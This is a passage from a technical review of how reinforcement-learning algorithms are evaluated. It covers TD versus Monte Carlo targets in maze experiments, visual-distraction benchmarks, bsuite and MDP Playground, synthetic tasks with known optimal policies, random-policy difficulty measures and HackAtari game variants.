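Independent work gives this some support. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) reports that networks trained with TD updates generalised worse than networks trained with supervised learning, even with the same data and final targets, but it does not fully explain why. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed theoretically that TD pushes a network to fit abrupt changes in the value function early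 in training, which discourages generalisation. In tasks with frequent rewards, their TD-trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random weights. Weaker generalisation would be a handicap in a maze where the same corridor can look 90 different ways.

Avoiding bootstrapping is not enough, though. Full-episode rollouts also inherit no error from the network, but they did worse than 20-step rollouts in the mazes. Monte Carlo does not always predict more accurately than TD, either. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, TD gave steadier estimates, and the mean squared errors were almost equal: 0.06 for TD and 0.05 for Monte Carlo on one set of tasks, and 0.03 for both on another.

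### From two grids to 90 textures

The order of the algorithms changes along the sequence:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Coordinate grid | Every agent solves the task, and the 5-step TD agents do best |
| Coded grid | The 5-step TD agents do best |
| Basic maze | Q_MC and the 20-step TD agents are roughly level, and the 5-step agents fall behind |
| Textured maze | Q_MC does best |

Amiranashvili and colleagues chart these results without giving exact scores, so the size of each interaction is uncertain. But the reversal is large, since the 5-step agents go from first place in the coded grid to last in the basic maze. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to perception.

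However, the move from grid to maze changes much more than the input. The agent goes from an open room with four kits to a maze with 16, and it has different actions. It knows where everything is in the room but sees only what is in front of it in the maze, and missing information tends to favour Monte Carlo. The network changes from fully connected layers to a convolutional network, a type designed for images. This matters because Bortkiewicz and colleagues found a bigger gap between small and large networks than between TD and Monte Carlo. The score also changes, from total reward in the grids to final health in the mazes.

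The distance to the next reward may alone explain the 5-step agents' results. With four kits on random squares of an 8 by 8 room, the nearest is about three steps away, so a 5-step rollout usually reaches it. In the basic maze, an agent that keeps its health steady picks up a kit about every 27 steps, so most 5-step rollouts contain no reward. Agents with short rollouts should therefore do well in the room and badly in the maze, however easy the images are.

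The other two steps are easier to interpret. Going from coordinates to the coded grid changes only the input, and the 5-step agents stay ahead. This is mild evidence against the idea that TD does well only where a network can memorise every state. Amiranashvili and colleagues say such memorisation is easy in grid worlds, but their room has about 38 million arrangements of one agent and four kits, too many to visit repeatedly in 60 million training steps.

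Only the step from the basic maze to the textured one changes nothing but the images. The maze, the kits, the networks and the amount of training stay the same. Q_MC matches the 20-step agents in the basic maze and outperforms them in the textured one, which is the best evidence in the sequence that harder perception favours Q_MC. In 60 million steps an agent can complete about 114,000 full episodes, or roughly 1,270 for each of the 90 sets of textures. The evaluation uses the same sets, so it measures how well agents learn from varied images but doesn't test them on unfamiliar ones.

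If the walls of the basic maze look different from place to place, an agent can learn to recognise where it is. This is much harder with 90 sets of textures, so the textured maze may in practice also hide more of the state. Giving every agent its position in both mazes would show whether this matters.

### Training perception and control separately

Amiranashvili and colleagues also tested perception more directly, in the battle scenario. They first had a fully trained agent play with a fixed policy while a new network learned to predict its returns, using either 20-step Q or Q_MC targets. After 20 million steps they froze the layers that process the image and the readings. They then reset the top two layers and trained those for another 40 million steps, again with either 20-step Q or Q_MC. The scores are monsters killed:

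| Perception trained with | Control trained with 20-step Q | Control trained with Q_MC |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step Q | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Q_MC | 31.8 | 35.2 |
| Q_MC with a single prediction head | 30.8 | 30.6 |

Replacing TD-trained perception with Q_MC-trained perception adds 13.8 points under TD control and 15.3 under Monte Carlo control. Switching from TD to Monte Carlo control with the same perception adds only 1.9 or 3.4 points. The TD agent gains almost as much from Q_MC's features as the Monte Carlo agent does, so the advantage doesn't come only from Q_MC working well with its own features.

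Q_MC normally has six prediction heads (sets of outputs), one for each horizon, which might have trained the perception layers better. The last row tests Q_MC with a single head, and the scores are still more than 10 points above those with TD-trained perception. The extra heads may help a little, since Q_MC control drops from 35.2 to 30.6 without them. The choice of fixed policy doesn't explain the result either. All the scores in the table come from perception trained while a Q_MC agent played. When a 20-step Q agent played instead, TD-trained perception led to scores of 16.2 and 20.3, and Q_MC-trained perception to 30.6 and 30.4.

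TD can train perception well when all layers are trained together. An ordinary 20-step Q agent, which trains this way with TD targets, kills 32.4 monsters, far more than the 18.0 it kills with frozen TD-trained layers. Something about the separate training must therefore have hurt TD in particular. Twenty million steps may have been too few, or TD may learn useful features only while the agent's own behaviour improves. The gap of about 14 points therefore overstates the difference in normal training, where Q_MC leads 20-step Q by only 3.5 points.

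The experiment also does not show which property of Q_MC helps. Its targets contain no estimates, but they also stop after 32 steps, while 20-step Q predicts rewards much further ahead. Rewards in the next few seconds depend mostly on what is visible now, such as a monster in the corridor, so predicting them might train the perception layers better. Training these layers on the discounted return of whole episodes would separate the two explanations, because that target has no estimates and no short horizon. If the resulting perception were as poor as with TD training, the short horizon would be the more likely cause of Q_MC's advantage.

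An agent with frozen layers can also score low even if those layers kept the relevant facts. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes agents that learned Pong on top of frozen perception layers with random weights. On ordinary screens, none reached a score of 18 in 50 million steps. On centred screens (centring normally means shifting the pixel values so that they average zero), all 18 runs reached it in under 5 million. Both groups used the same kind of random layers, so a numerical property of the input determined whether the layers above could learn. The TD-trained layers in the battle scenario may have had a similar problem.

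One way to check is to use a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses probes to distinguish a perception gap, where the network could represent the state but the trained agent's activity doesn't reveal it, from a planning gap, where the probe can recover the state but the reward stays low. Probing the frozen battle networks for monster positions, for example, would show which gap the TD-trained layers had.

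### The same task as a vector or an image

The jump from grid to maze shows why it is useful to change the observation without changing the task. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) introduced Pharos, a software library that does this. For each task, Pharos can give the agent either an image or a short vector that fully describes the state, while the states, actions, transitions and rewards stay the same.

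They wanted to know whether existing measures of difficulty work for deep reinforcement learning. These measures come from the theory of tabular agents, which store a separate value for every action in every state. One measure is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, assuming the best policy for the trip. Another uses the suboptimality gaps,

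$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

where the star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The gap is what an agent loses by choosing $a$ instead of the best action. The measure adds up $1/\Delta$ over the suboptimal actions, so a mistake that costs 0.5 contributes 2 and one that costs 0.01 contributes 100, because small differences are hard to detect. A third measure, the effective horizon, is roughly how far ahead an agent has to search to choose well. All three are the same whether the agent sees an image or a vector.

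The study covers two kinds of small grid task with fewer than 100 states, and simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout with up to millions of states. Conserva and colleagues trained DQN with both kinds of observation, for 50,000 steps on the small tasks and 600,000 on the large ones, with five runs each. They then repeated the experiments with PPO. Here are the returns for three of the tasks, without added randomness:

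| Task | DQN, image | DQN, vector | PPO, image | PPO, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Breakout, 12 high, 10 columns, small paddle | 49.84 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 3.50 |
| Freeway, lane length 5, fast player | −2.42 | −7.76 | −7.27 | −0.01 |

In frozen lake, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, DQN nearly always succeeds with vectors and never with images. In Breakout it does better with images, so an image is not always the harder input. A vector that lists the state of many bricks may suit a neural network badly, while a convolutional network can use the bricks' layout on the screen.

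Conserva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the results of DQN and PPO and conclude that their main findings don't depend on the agent. But results across very different tasks can correlate highly even when some rankings change. In nine of the ten Freeway versions without added randomness, the better input differs between the two algorithms. DQN has the higher return with images and PPO has the higher return with vectors, so this interaction doesn't depend on the scale of the averages. It may not reflect much skill, though. Agents lose points for collisions in these versions, and an agent that never enters the road presumably scores about 0, so PPO's −0.01 could come from standing still. PPO's scores also vary a lot between runs.

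Conserva and colleagues tested the difficulty measures by using them to predict DQN's regret, or lost reward. A single linear model for all tasks explained 9% of the variation in regret ($R^2$ = 0.09). Separate models for image and vector observations explained 30% and 60%, respectively. They conclude that the difficulty of representation dominates and that the tabular measures do not capture it.

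The measures can't capture a difference between two versions of the same task, so the second half of this conclusion holds. The 9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model included the type of observation only as the same constant adjustment for every task. Images raise DQN's regret on the simple grids and lower it on Breakout, so these effects largely cancel. Models fitted to one kind of task at a time, which avoid this problem, explained 96% of the variation in frozen lake, 92% in Breakout, 67% in Freeway and 42% in the simple grids. This suggests the tabular measures are more useful within one kind of task than the overall figure implies, although models with this many parameters can also fit noise.

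As in the grids and mazes, the network changes with the input. Conserva and colleagues used convolutional layers for images and fully connected ones for vectors. This is hard to avoid, but it means they compared two combinations of input and network rather than inputs alone. *TwinJEPA* (2026) doesn't compare returns from vectors and images directly, because the network, the batch size and the length of training all differ.

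### Visual distraction

Changing irrelevant parts of the image avoids this problem, because every version can use the same network. MDP Playground can transform the images of its small tasks, and other researchers have recoloured Atari games. However, other settings often change along with the distraction. *StarWM* (2026) describes agents that trained for 1 million steps with plain or shuffled-video backgrounds but 3 million with ordinary video, to give them time to converge. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) makes a better matched comparison, testing predictive models on recordings with the same actions and goal but with zero to eight moving lookalike objects added.

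The most tightly controlled recent test for agents comes from Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*. Their agent runs and jumps through a two-dimensional platform game, and the software can change the background, the colours or the lighting without affecting the movement or rewards. They train an agent with one look and test it with another. To see why this isolates vision, let $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ be the probability that look $\xi$ shows image $o$ in state $s$. An agent with policy $\pi(a\mid o)$ then chooses action $a$ in that state with probability

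$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s).$$

Suppose an agent at the edge of a gap jumps 95% of the time with the visuals it was trained on and 20% of the time under a colour filter. The filter has the same effect as replacing the agent with one that jumps 20% of the time in that state. Since the game itself hasn't changed, any drop in performance must come from such changes in behaviour. The argument assumes that the agent reacts only to the current image, which is how Cherepanov and colleagues trained theirs.

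They tested PPO on 34 pairs of looks, with ten runs of 25 million steps per pair. These are the average success rates:

| What changes | Training look | New look |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Moving distractors | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters | 0.83 | 0.11 |

An agent that ignores the image and always jumps to the right succeeds 59% of the time, but its return is very poor because jumping loses points. With a filter, the trained agents succeed much less often than this, so the altered images mislead them. Their average distance falls by only 12%. The success rate falls more sharply, partly because an agent must travel 490 units of a course of about 500 to succeed, so stopping slightly early counts as a failure.

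Agents cope much better with new images when they train on varied ones. Agents trained on a black background lost 93% of their success rate when tested on 128 different pictures, while agents trained on three pictures lost none when tested on another one. The agents in the textured maze trained on 90 different looks, so they might have coped well with new textures too, but nobody tested this.

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with PPO, and they warn that different changes might be difficult for other algorithms. They also report the best value from each run, which biases the scores upwards, as it does in Atari. Above all, the benchmark measures how well a trained agent performs when the appearance changes, whereas the mazes measure how well an agent learns with each appearance.

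Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, trained agents from scratch at each level. They ran seven algorithms on 14 simulated movement tasks with six backgrounds: plain, grey or colour photographs, grey or colour video, and random noise in every background pixel. Grey video, which earlier studies often used as a distraction, was barely harder than a plain background for some algorithms, including SAC. Random noise was the hardest, although a person could easily ignore it. The number of distracting details a person notices is evidently a poor guide to perceptual complexity for a network. The hyperparameters came from earlier work with plain and grey backgrounds, so unequal tuning may explain some of the difference between backgrounds.

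Luo and colleagues' seven algorithms all build on SAC, which bootstraps, and Cherepanov and colleagues did not test a finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent either. Neither study can therefore confirm or refute the result from the textured maze. An experimenter could test it well with Luo and colleagues' design by replacing the seven algorithms with 5-step Q, 20-step Q, whole-episode rollouts and Q_MC, and choosing tasks with a small set of actions.

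## Test suites made of small adjustable tasks

Most of the experiments so far needed an environment built or edited for a single study. Since 2019, researchers have also published libraries of small tasks with adjustable settings, which let anyone run a single-factor test on a new algorithm within minutes.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a library from DeepMind. Each bsuite experiment has a set of environments (usually one task with one setting varied), a fixed number of episodes, and a fixed rule for turning the results into a score from 0 to 1. Osband and colleagues wanted each experiment to be targeted (performance reflects one key issue), simple (nothing else interferes), challenging (it pushes agents beyond their normal range), scalable (it shows how performance changes with the size of the problem) and fast (results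 arrive within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor). Running DQN on the whole suite cost less than $6 at 2019 cloud prices.

The software combines the task scores into a score for each of seven abilities, including memory, exploration and robustness to noise. According to ICLR Blogposts' *bsuite applications*, the central premise is that an agent that scores high on tasks targeting an ability is much more likely to have that ability.

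### Remembering one cue

In the "memory length" experiment, the agent sees a cue of 1 or −1 at the first step and no cue afterwards. At the last of $N$ steps, it has to choose the action that matches the cue. It earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and its earlier actions don't matter. $N$ ranges from 1 to 100.

DQN has no memory and learned nothing at lengths above 1. An A2C agent with a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next, did well up to $N=30$ and guessed beyond that. The cut-off is sharp because training traced each error back through at most 30 steps. In longer episodes, a wrong answer at the end never changed how the network handled the cue at the start, so the agent never learned to remember it.

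Osband and colleagues give this explanation and count the match with theory as a success. But the explanation also means the experiment measured a training setting, and the same network might hold a cue for much longer if training reached further back. Someone who saw only the memory score wouldn't know whether to change the network or the setting.

The scoring rule adds another complication. A run passes if its average regret over 10,000 episodes is below 75% of a random agent's. Guessing earns 0 on average and a perfect agent earns 1, so each episode of guessing adds 1 to the expected regret. Suppose three agents guess for a while and then answer perfectly:

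| Episodes of guessing | Average regret | Pass or fail | Score on a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | Pass | 0.99 |
| 7,400 | 0.74 | Pass | 0.26 |
| 7,600 | 0.76 | Fail | 0.24 |

Scoring with the threshold hides a huge difference between the top two agents and makes the bottom two look very different. The paper's main text specifies the threshold and 10,000 episodes, while its appendix specifies the continuous scale and 1,000 episodes. Comparing published memory scores therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

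### Finding one path in 2^N

The "deep sea" experiment tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N$ by $N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right reduces the agent's reward by $0.01/N$, and only an agent that moves right at every step gets the reward of 1. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

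Random play takes the right path with probability $2^{-N}$:

| | $N=10$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one episode | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in $1.13\times10^{15}$ |
| Expected successes in 10,000 episodes | 9.8 | $8.9\times10^{-12}$ |

At $N=10$, a random agent is almost certain to find the reward at least once in 10,000 episodes. At $N=50$, the chance is about 1 in 113 billion. The small penalties make the reward even harder to find, because an agent that learns only from them learns to go left.

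DQN and A2C failed on the larger grids, while Bootstrapped DQN, a variant that trains several value networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration, kept learning as the grid grew. Its name refers to a statistical resampling method, not to TD bootstrapping. A larger grid also has more states and a longer wait for the reward, so DQN's failure alone doesn't prove that exploration is the problem. The comparison with Bootstrapped DQN is better evidence because the two agents score almost the same on everything except exploration. Osband and colleagues also varied the number of networks and found that Bootstrapped DQN couldn't solve the large grids with fewer than 10.

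Here a run passes if its average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than $2^N$ episodes. An agent that fails for 2,000 episodes and then always succeeds reaches this threshold after about 2,200 episodes. With the same learning curve, it would therefore fail the easy level at $N=10$, where the limit is 1,024 episodes, and pass the hard one at $N=20$, where the limit is over a million. The rule is reasonable, because random play would also have found the reward by then at $N=10$, but the score doesn't measure speed of learning.

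### Five levels of noise

bsuite tests the effect of noise by repeating five basic tasks with random numbers added to the rewards. The numbers average zero and have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, with four runs at each noise level. This is much closer to pure noise than the health-based reward in the kit maze.

In the simplest of the five tasks, the agent picks one of 11 options worth 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each reward. If it tries two options $n$ times each, the difference between their average rewards has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing this to 0.1, the true gap between the best two options, takes 200 tries of each at $\sigma=1$ and 20,000 at $\sigma=10$. A run has 10,000 episodes, so at the highest noise level an agent can learn to avoid the worst options but can't reliably find the best one.

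Averaging scores over all five noise levels can also hide which algorithm does better at which level. If algorithm A scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 as noise increases and algorithm B scores 0.6 throughout, both average 0.6, although A is better at the three lowest levels and B at the two highest.

### MDP Playground

Rajan and colleagues object that bsuite's factors can't be adjusted independently. bsuite collects existing tasks, so its memory and exploration tests are different environments, and an experimenter can't freely combine their difficulties in one base task. This limits bsuite's use for studying how factors interact, but it matters less for testing one factor at a time, since most bsuite experiments change only one setting.

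MDP Playground is a task generator built by Rajan and colleagues. In their experiments, the basic task has eight states, two of which end the episode, and eight actions with randomly assigned effects. Experimenters can adjust the reward delay, the density of rewards, the noise in rewards or in the effects of actions, the number of irrelevant inputs and the form of the observations. Tasks with continuous movement add settings such as target size and time step length. The finding about time steps also held in larger simulated robot tasks.

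A task can also require the agent to visit $n$ different states in a particular order to earn a reward. Reward density is the share of possible sequences that earn a reward. With six states that don't end the episode and $n=3$, there are $6\times5\times4=120$ possible sequences. At a density of 0.25, the program randomly chooses 30 of them to reward.

Independent settings can still have overlapping effects. At this density, an agent moving at random from a given state has a $\tfrac58\times\tfrac14\approx16\%$ chance of completing a rewarded sequence of two states on its next move, because five of the eight moves lead to a new state that doesn't end the episode. A sequence of three requires two suitable moves, which lowers the chance to $\tfrac58\times\tfrac48\times\tfrac14\approx8\%$. Longer sequences therefore make rewards rarer in practice, even though the density setting stays the same.

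A shared base task lets experimenters measure such interactions directly. When Rajan and colleagues trained A3C with random errors in the effects of its actions, it did better in later tests without errors, perhaps because the errors made it explore. The improvement was clear only when the reward noise had a standard deviation of 1 or less.

A DQN run of 20,000 steps takes about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so testing five delays with ten runs each takes about half an hour. One DQN run on Atari took Rajan and colleagues four days of processor time, roughly 10,000 times as long. A3C learned more slowly on the small tasks and trained for 150,000 steps, so direct comparisons with DQN are less reliable than the trends within each algorithm.

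### Moving polygons and broken code

MDP Playground can also show each state as a picture of a regular polygon, with more sides for higher-numbered states. It can randomly shift, resize, rotate or flip the polygon every time the agent sees it. Agents did worse as it applied more of these changes, and DQN's performance fell more than Rainbow's or A3C's.

Shifting was the hardest change, which surprised Rajan and colleagues because convolutional networks are supposed to cope well with objects that move around the image. Shifting also produced the largest number of different pictures. DQN improved when they allowed fewer positions, and restricting the other changes had a similar but weaker effect, so the variety of pictures explains at least part of the difficulty. Testing whether shifting is also harder in itself would require giving every type of change the same number of possible pictures.

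These small tasks also exposed two faults in existing software. The score of bsuite's DQN agent rose in proportion to the reward density, but the scores of other bsuite agents didn't. Rajan and colleagues checked the DQN agent's settings and found that it took random actions at a fixed rate throughout training, whereas the other agents explored less over time. They think DQN therefore explored too little early on and too much later. This may have lowered its scores on several bsuite tasks, but it can't explain the failure in deep sea at $N=50$, where even fully random play has almost no chance of succeeding.

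The other fault was in version 0.9.0 of Ray, a widely used library. Rainbow failed to learn where the simpler DQN succeeded. Rajan and colleagues switched off Rainbow's additions one at a time on the polygon task, and Rainbow learned only without noisy networks, a component that adds adjustable randomness to the network's weights to encourage exploration. Ray's version of this component was broken, and the fault also affected results on Atari. A researcher who compared the two algorithms on Atari with this library could have concluded that DQN was better.

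### Starting from the optimal policy

On most tasks, nobody knows the best possible score. If one agent scores 60 and another 50, both could be close to the optimum or far from it. Two groups addressed this in 2026 by choosing the optimum first and then building a task to match it.

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate a random neural network and declare its output to be the optimal action in every state. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The agent's reward depends on its error, the average distance between its action and the optimal one:

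$$\text{reward}=\max\bigl(0,\;4\,(0.25-\text{error})\bigr).$$

If the optimal action is (0.2, 0.9) and the agent chooses (0.3, 0.8), the error is 0.1 and the reward is 0.6. A perfect action earns 1, so the agent's regret at that step is 0.4. The cut-off is 0.25 because an agent that always chooses 0.5 has this error on average. Such an agent still earns some reward when the optimal action is near the middle, although Pleiss and colleagues say it earns nothing. With four action numbers, its reward averages about 12% of the maximum.

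A separate formula determines the agent's next state and keeps the states evenly spread. Because the agent can earn the full reward in every state, it never has to give up reward now to reach a better state later. The tasks therefore test how well an agent learns which action fits which state, but not how well it plans.

The tasks from Pleiss and colleagues let researchers adjust the number of state inputs, the number of values in each action, the complexity of the optimal policy, the minimum reward that counts, how easily poor play ends an episode and how often the environment gives rewards. When rewards are infrequent, the agent sees the reward it has accumulated so far, which avoids the hidden information that complicated the delayed rewards in the kit maze.

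They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 with ten runs per setting and standard hyperparameters. TD3, like SAC, is an actor-critic method for continuous actions. PPO handled infrequent rewards best but was more sensitive to a high minimum reward. SAC was the most robust to large state and action spaces. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance dropped fastest as the tasks grew.

Larger action spaces also make rewards rarer, which may account for part of TD3's decline. An agent earns a reward only if its average error is below 0.25. Uniformly random actions achieve this about 44% of the time when actions have one number, about 25% when they have four, and under 8% when they have 16, because good and bad guesses average out.

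Because the optimal action is known in every state, researchers can also test agents outside the training range. Pleiss and colleagues tested agents on 50,000 states inside that range and in five bands around it. Performance fell by an average of 1.4% in the nearest band and 5.1% in the farthest. Agents that did better inside the range declined more outside it, partly because poor agents had less room to decline (a floor effect).

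### Working backwards from the value function

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, build tasks in which the agent has to balance present costs against future ones. They choose a value function and solve for rules that make it optimal, whereas normally the rules are given and the optimal value function is unknown.

For example, suppose a task's state is a single number $s$. The agent wants to keep $s$ near zero, and each step costs $s^2+3a^2$, where $a$ is its action. If we ignore noise for now, the next state is $fs+a$. We want to find the $f$ that makes the lowest possible total discounted cost from state $s$ equal to $10s^2$, with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$.

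The best action minimises its own cost plus the discounted future cost:

$$3a^2+0.9\times10\,(fs+a)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a=-0.75fs$, where the expression equals $2.25f^2s^2$. Adding the cost $s^2$ of the current state has to give the chosen total:

$$10s^2=s^2+2.25f^2s^2.$$

This gives $f=2$. Without control, the state doubles at every step, but the optimal action, $a=-1.5s$, halves it. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a constant cost of $90\sigma^2$ and doesn't change the optimal action.

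We can now measure how far any agent is from optimal. Without noise, an agent that uses $a=-1.4s$ has a total cost of $10.18s^2$, which is 1.8% higher than the optimal cost.

Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same method to robot arms with several joints and to vehicles. They compared five algorithms, including DDPG, an older relative of TD3, and gave them matching starting states and noise. The table shows the average regret on the arm, where lower is better:

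| Algorithm | Varied starting states | One fixed starting state |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 214 | 83,100 |
| SAC | 690 | 90,300 |
| PPO | 1,510 | 4,080 |
| A2C | 8,240 | 57,800 |
| DDPG | 9,280 | 30,600 |

When the start is fixed instead of varied, TD3 drops from first to fourth and PPO rises from third to first. The evidence for PPO's lead with a fixed start is stronger than the evidence for TD3's lead over PPO with varied starts, where their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts help TD3 and SAC by filling their stores of past experience with more diverse situations.

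Every agent did far worse than the known optimum. TD3's cost, the best with varied starts, was about 60 times the optimal cost, and PPO's, the best with a fixed start, was about 66 times. An ordinary benchmark, with no known optimum, would have shown only which agent won each column. On the vehicle PPO won easily, but PPO and A2C also had much more training there than the other algorithms, so that result is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

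Regret on the arm grew when the agent's actions had a stronger effect. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to stronger control magnifying every mistake, even as it makes the optimal policy more effective. Their construction suggests that stability may also matter, because keeping the chosen optimal cost the same gives an agent with stronger control a less stable system. In the one-number task, for example, halving the effect of the action while keeping the same value function changes $f$ from 2 to 1.32. The arm's rules also depend on the strength of control, so this setting changes both.

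Ibrahim and colleagues also propose a rough difficulty index that rates weak control as harder. The trained agents had more trouble with strong control, the opposite of what the index predicts.

### Measuring difficulty with random policies

Other researchers have tried to measure difficulty without training any agent. They give a network random weights, let it act, record its returns and repeat this for thousands of networks. One measure based on these returns is policy information capacity (PIC):

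$$\text{PIC}=H(R)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(R\mid\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is the return, $\theta$ is the weights and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If half of the networks always score 1 and the rest always score 0, the weights determine the return completely and PIC is one bit. If every network scores 0 or 1 at random, PIC is zero. A high PIC is supposed to mean that a task is easy, since the choice of policy affects the return. A related measure, POIC, replaces the return with whether the agent behaved optimally.

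*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) checks both measures on tasks with a known order of difficulty. In each task, a robot arm has to reach a target. The arm has one link of 1 metre, one link of 1.65 metres or two links with a total length of 1.65 metres. Longer arms magnify errors in the joint angle, and a second joint makes control harder. Each arm has a version with frequent rewards for getting closer and a version with sparse rewards. SAC's learning curves, from five runs per task, confirmed the expected order. With sparse rewards, SAC needed an additional technique to solve the two-link task.

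Higher values in this table should mean easier tasks:

| Arm | PIC, frequent | PIC, sparse | POIC, frequent | POIC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

With frequent rewards, PIC ranks the three arms by difficulty in exactly the reverse order, and POIC rates the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. POIC also rates the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with frequent ones. Both measures rank the three arms correctly when rewards are sparse.

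Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random weights rarely produce a good policy, and that the measures therefore describe only poor policies. They also point out that random networks don't learn or explore the way an agent does during training.

The way they estimated PIC may be another reason for its errors. They sorted the returns into 100,000 bins but ran each network for only 500 episodes. The estimated entropy for one network therefore can't exceed $\ln 500\approx6.2$, while the estimate for all networks together can reach $\ln 100{,}000\approx11.5$. PIC could be as high as 5.3 even if the weights had no effect. With frequent rewards, the PIC values are all between 4.0 and 4.2. With sparse rewards, returns can only be whole numbers from −50 to 0, which largely avoids this problem, and PIC ranks the arms correctly. The binning doesn't explain the errors of POIC, which doesn't use the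 bins.

Nkhumise and colleagues propose repeating the measurement around the agent's current policy during training, or measuring how far random policies are from the optimal policy when it is known. The tasks of Pleiss and Ibrahim and their colleagues would suit the second proposal. But no single number can describe a task's difficulty for every algorithm. Deep sea with $N=50$ is practically impossible by the standard of random play, yet Bootstrapped DQN can learn it.

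## Controlled changes to the Atari games

Small generated tasks make it easy to isolate a factor, but most published scores come from Atari. A compromise is to change one thing in an Atari game, such as the colour of a paddle or the timing of the rewards.

As with the mazes, experimenters can train a new agent on each variant to see how well an algorithm learns it. They can also train an agent on the original game and test it on a variant to see what the agent relied on. An agent can fail this test even if the same algorithm easily learns the variant when trained on it, so readers need to know which design produced a score to interpret it.

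### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't simply rewrite a rule. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) instead changes numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to 0 turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take some work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only changing the other has any effect.

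That edit produces the best-known variant, "lazy enemy" Pong. In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the variant, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. The agent can still see the ball, and the scoring stays the same.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million frames, with three runs per game, and used both designs:

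| Game and change | Original game | Variant, without retraining | Variant, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

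In Pong, the agents trained on the variant do at least as well as the original agents do in the original game. The variant is therefore no harder to learn, and an agent can return the ball without relying on the opponent's paddle. The original agents' fall of almost 29 points must come from what they had learned, which was probably to watch the opponent instead of the ball.

The zeros in the last two rows need a different explanation, because PPO also scores 0 when it trains on those variants.

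### Seventeen games and 32 changes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested already trained agents on a much larger scale. HackAtari had by then grown to more than 224 variants of 33 games, and the researchers used 17 of these games with one to four changes each. They tested six screen-based algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many parallel agents. The agents trained on the original games, usually for 200 million frames. For each algorithm and game, three trained agents together played 30 episodes in every configuration.

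These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
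| Breakout, red bricks | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | not tested |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 | not tested |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the relative change:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_v-R_v)-(M_o-R_o)}{|M_o-R_o|}$$

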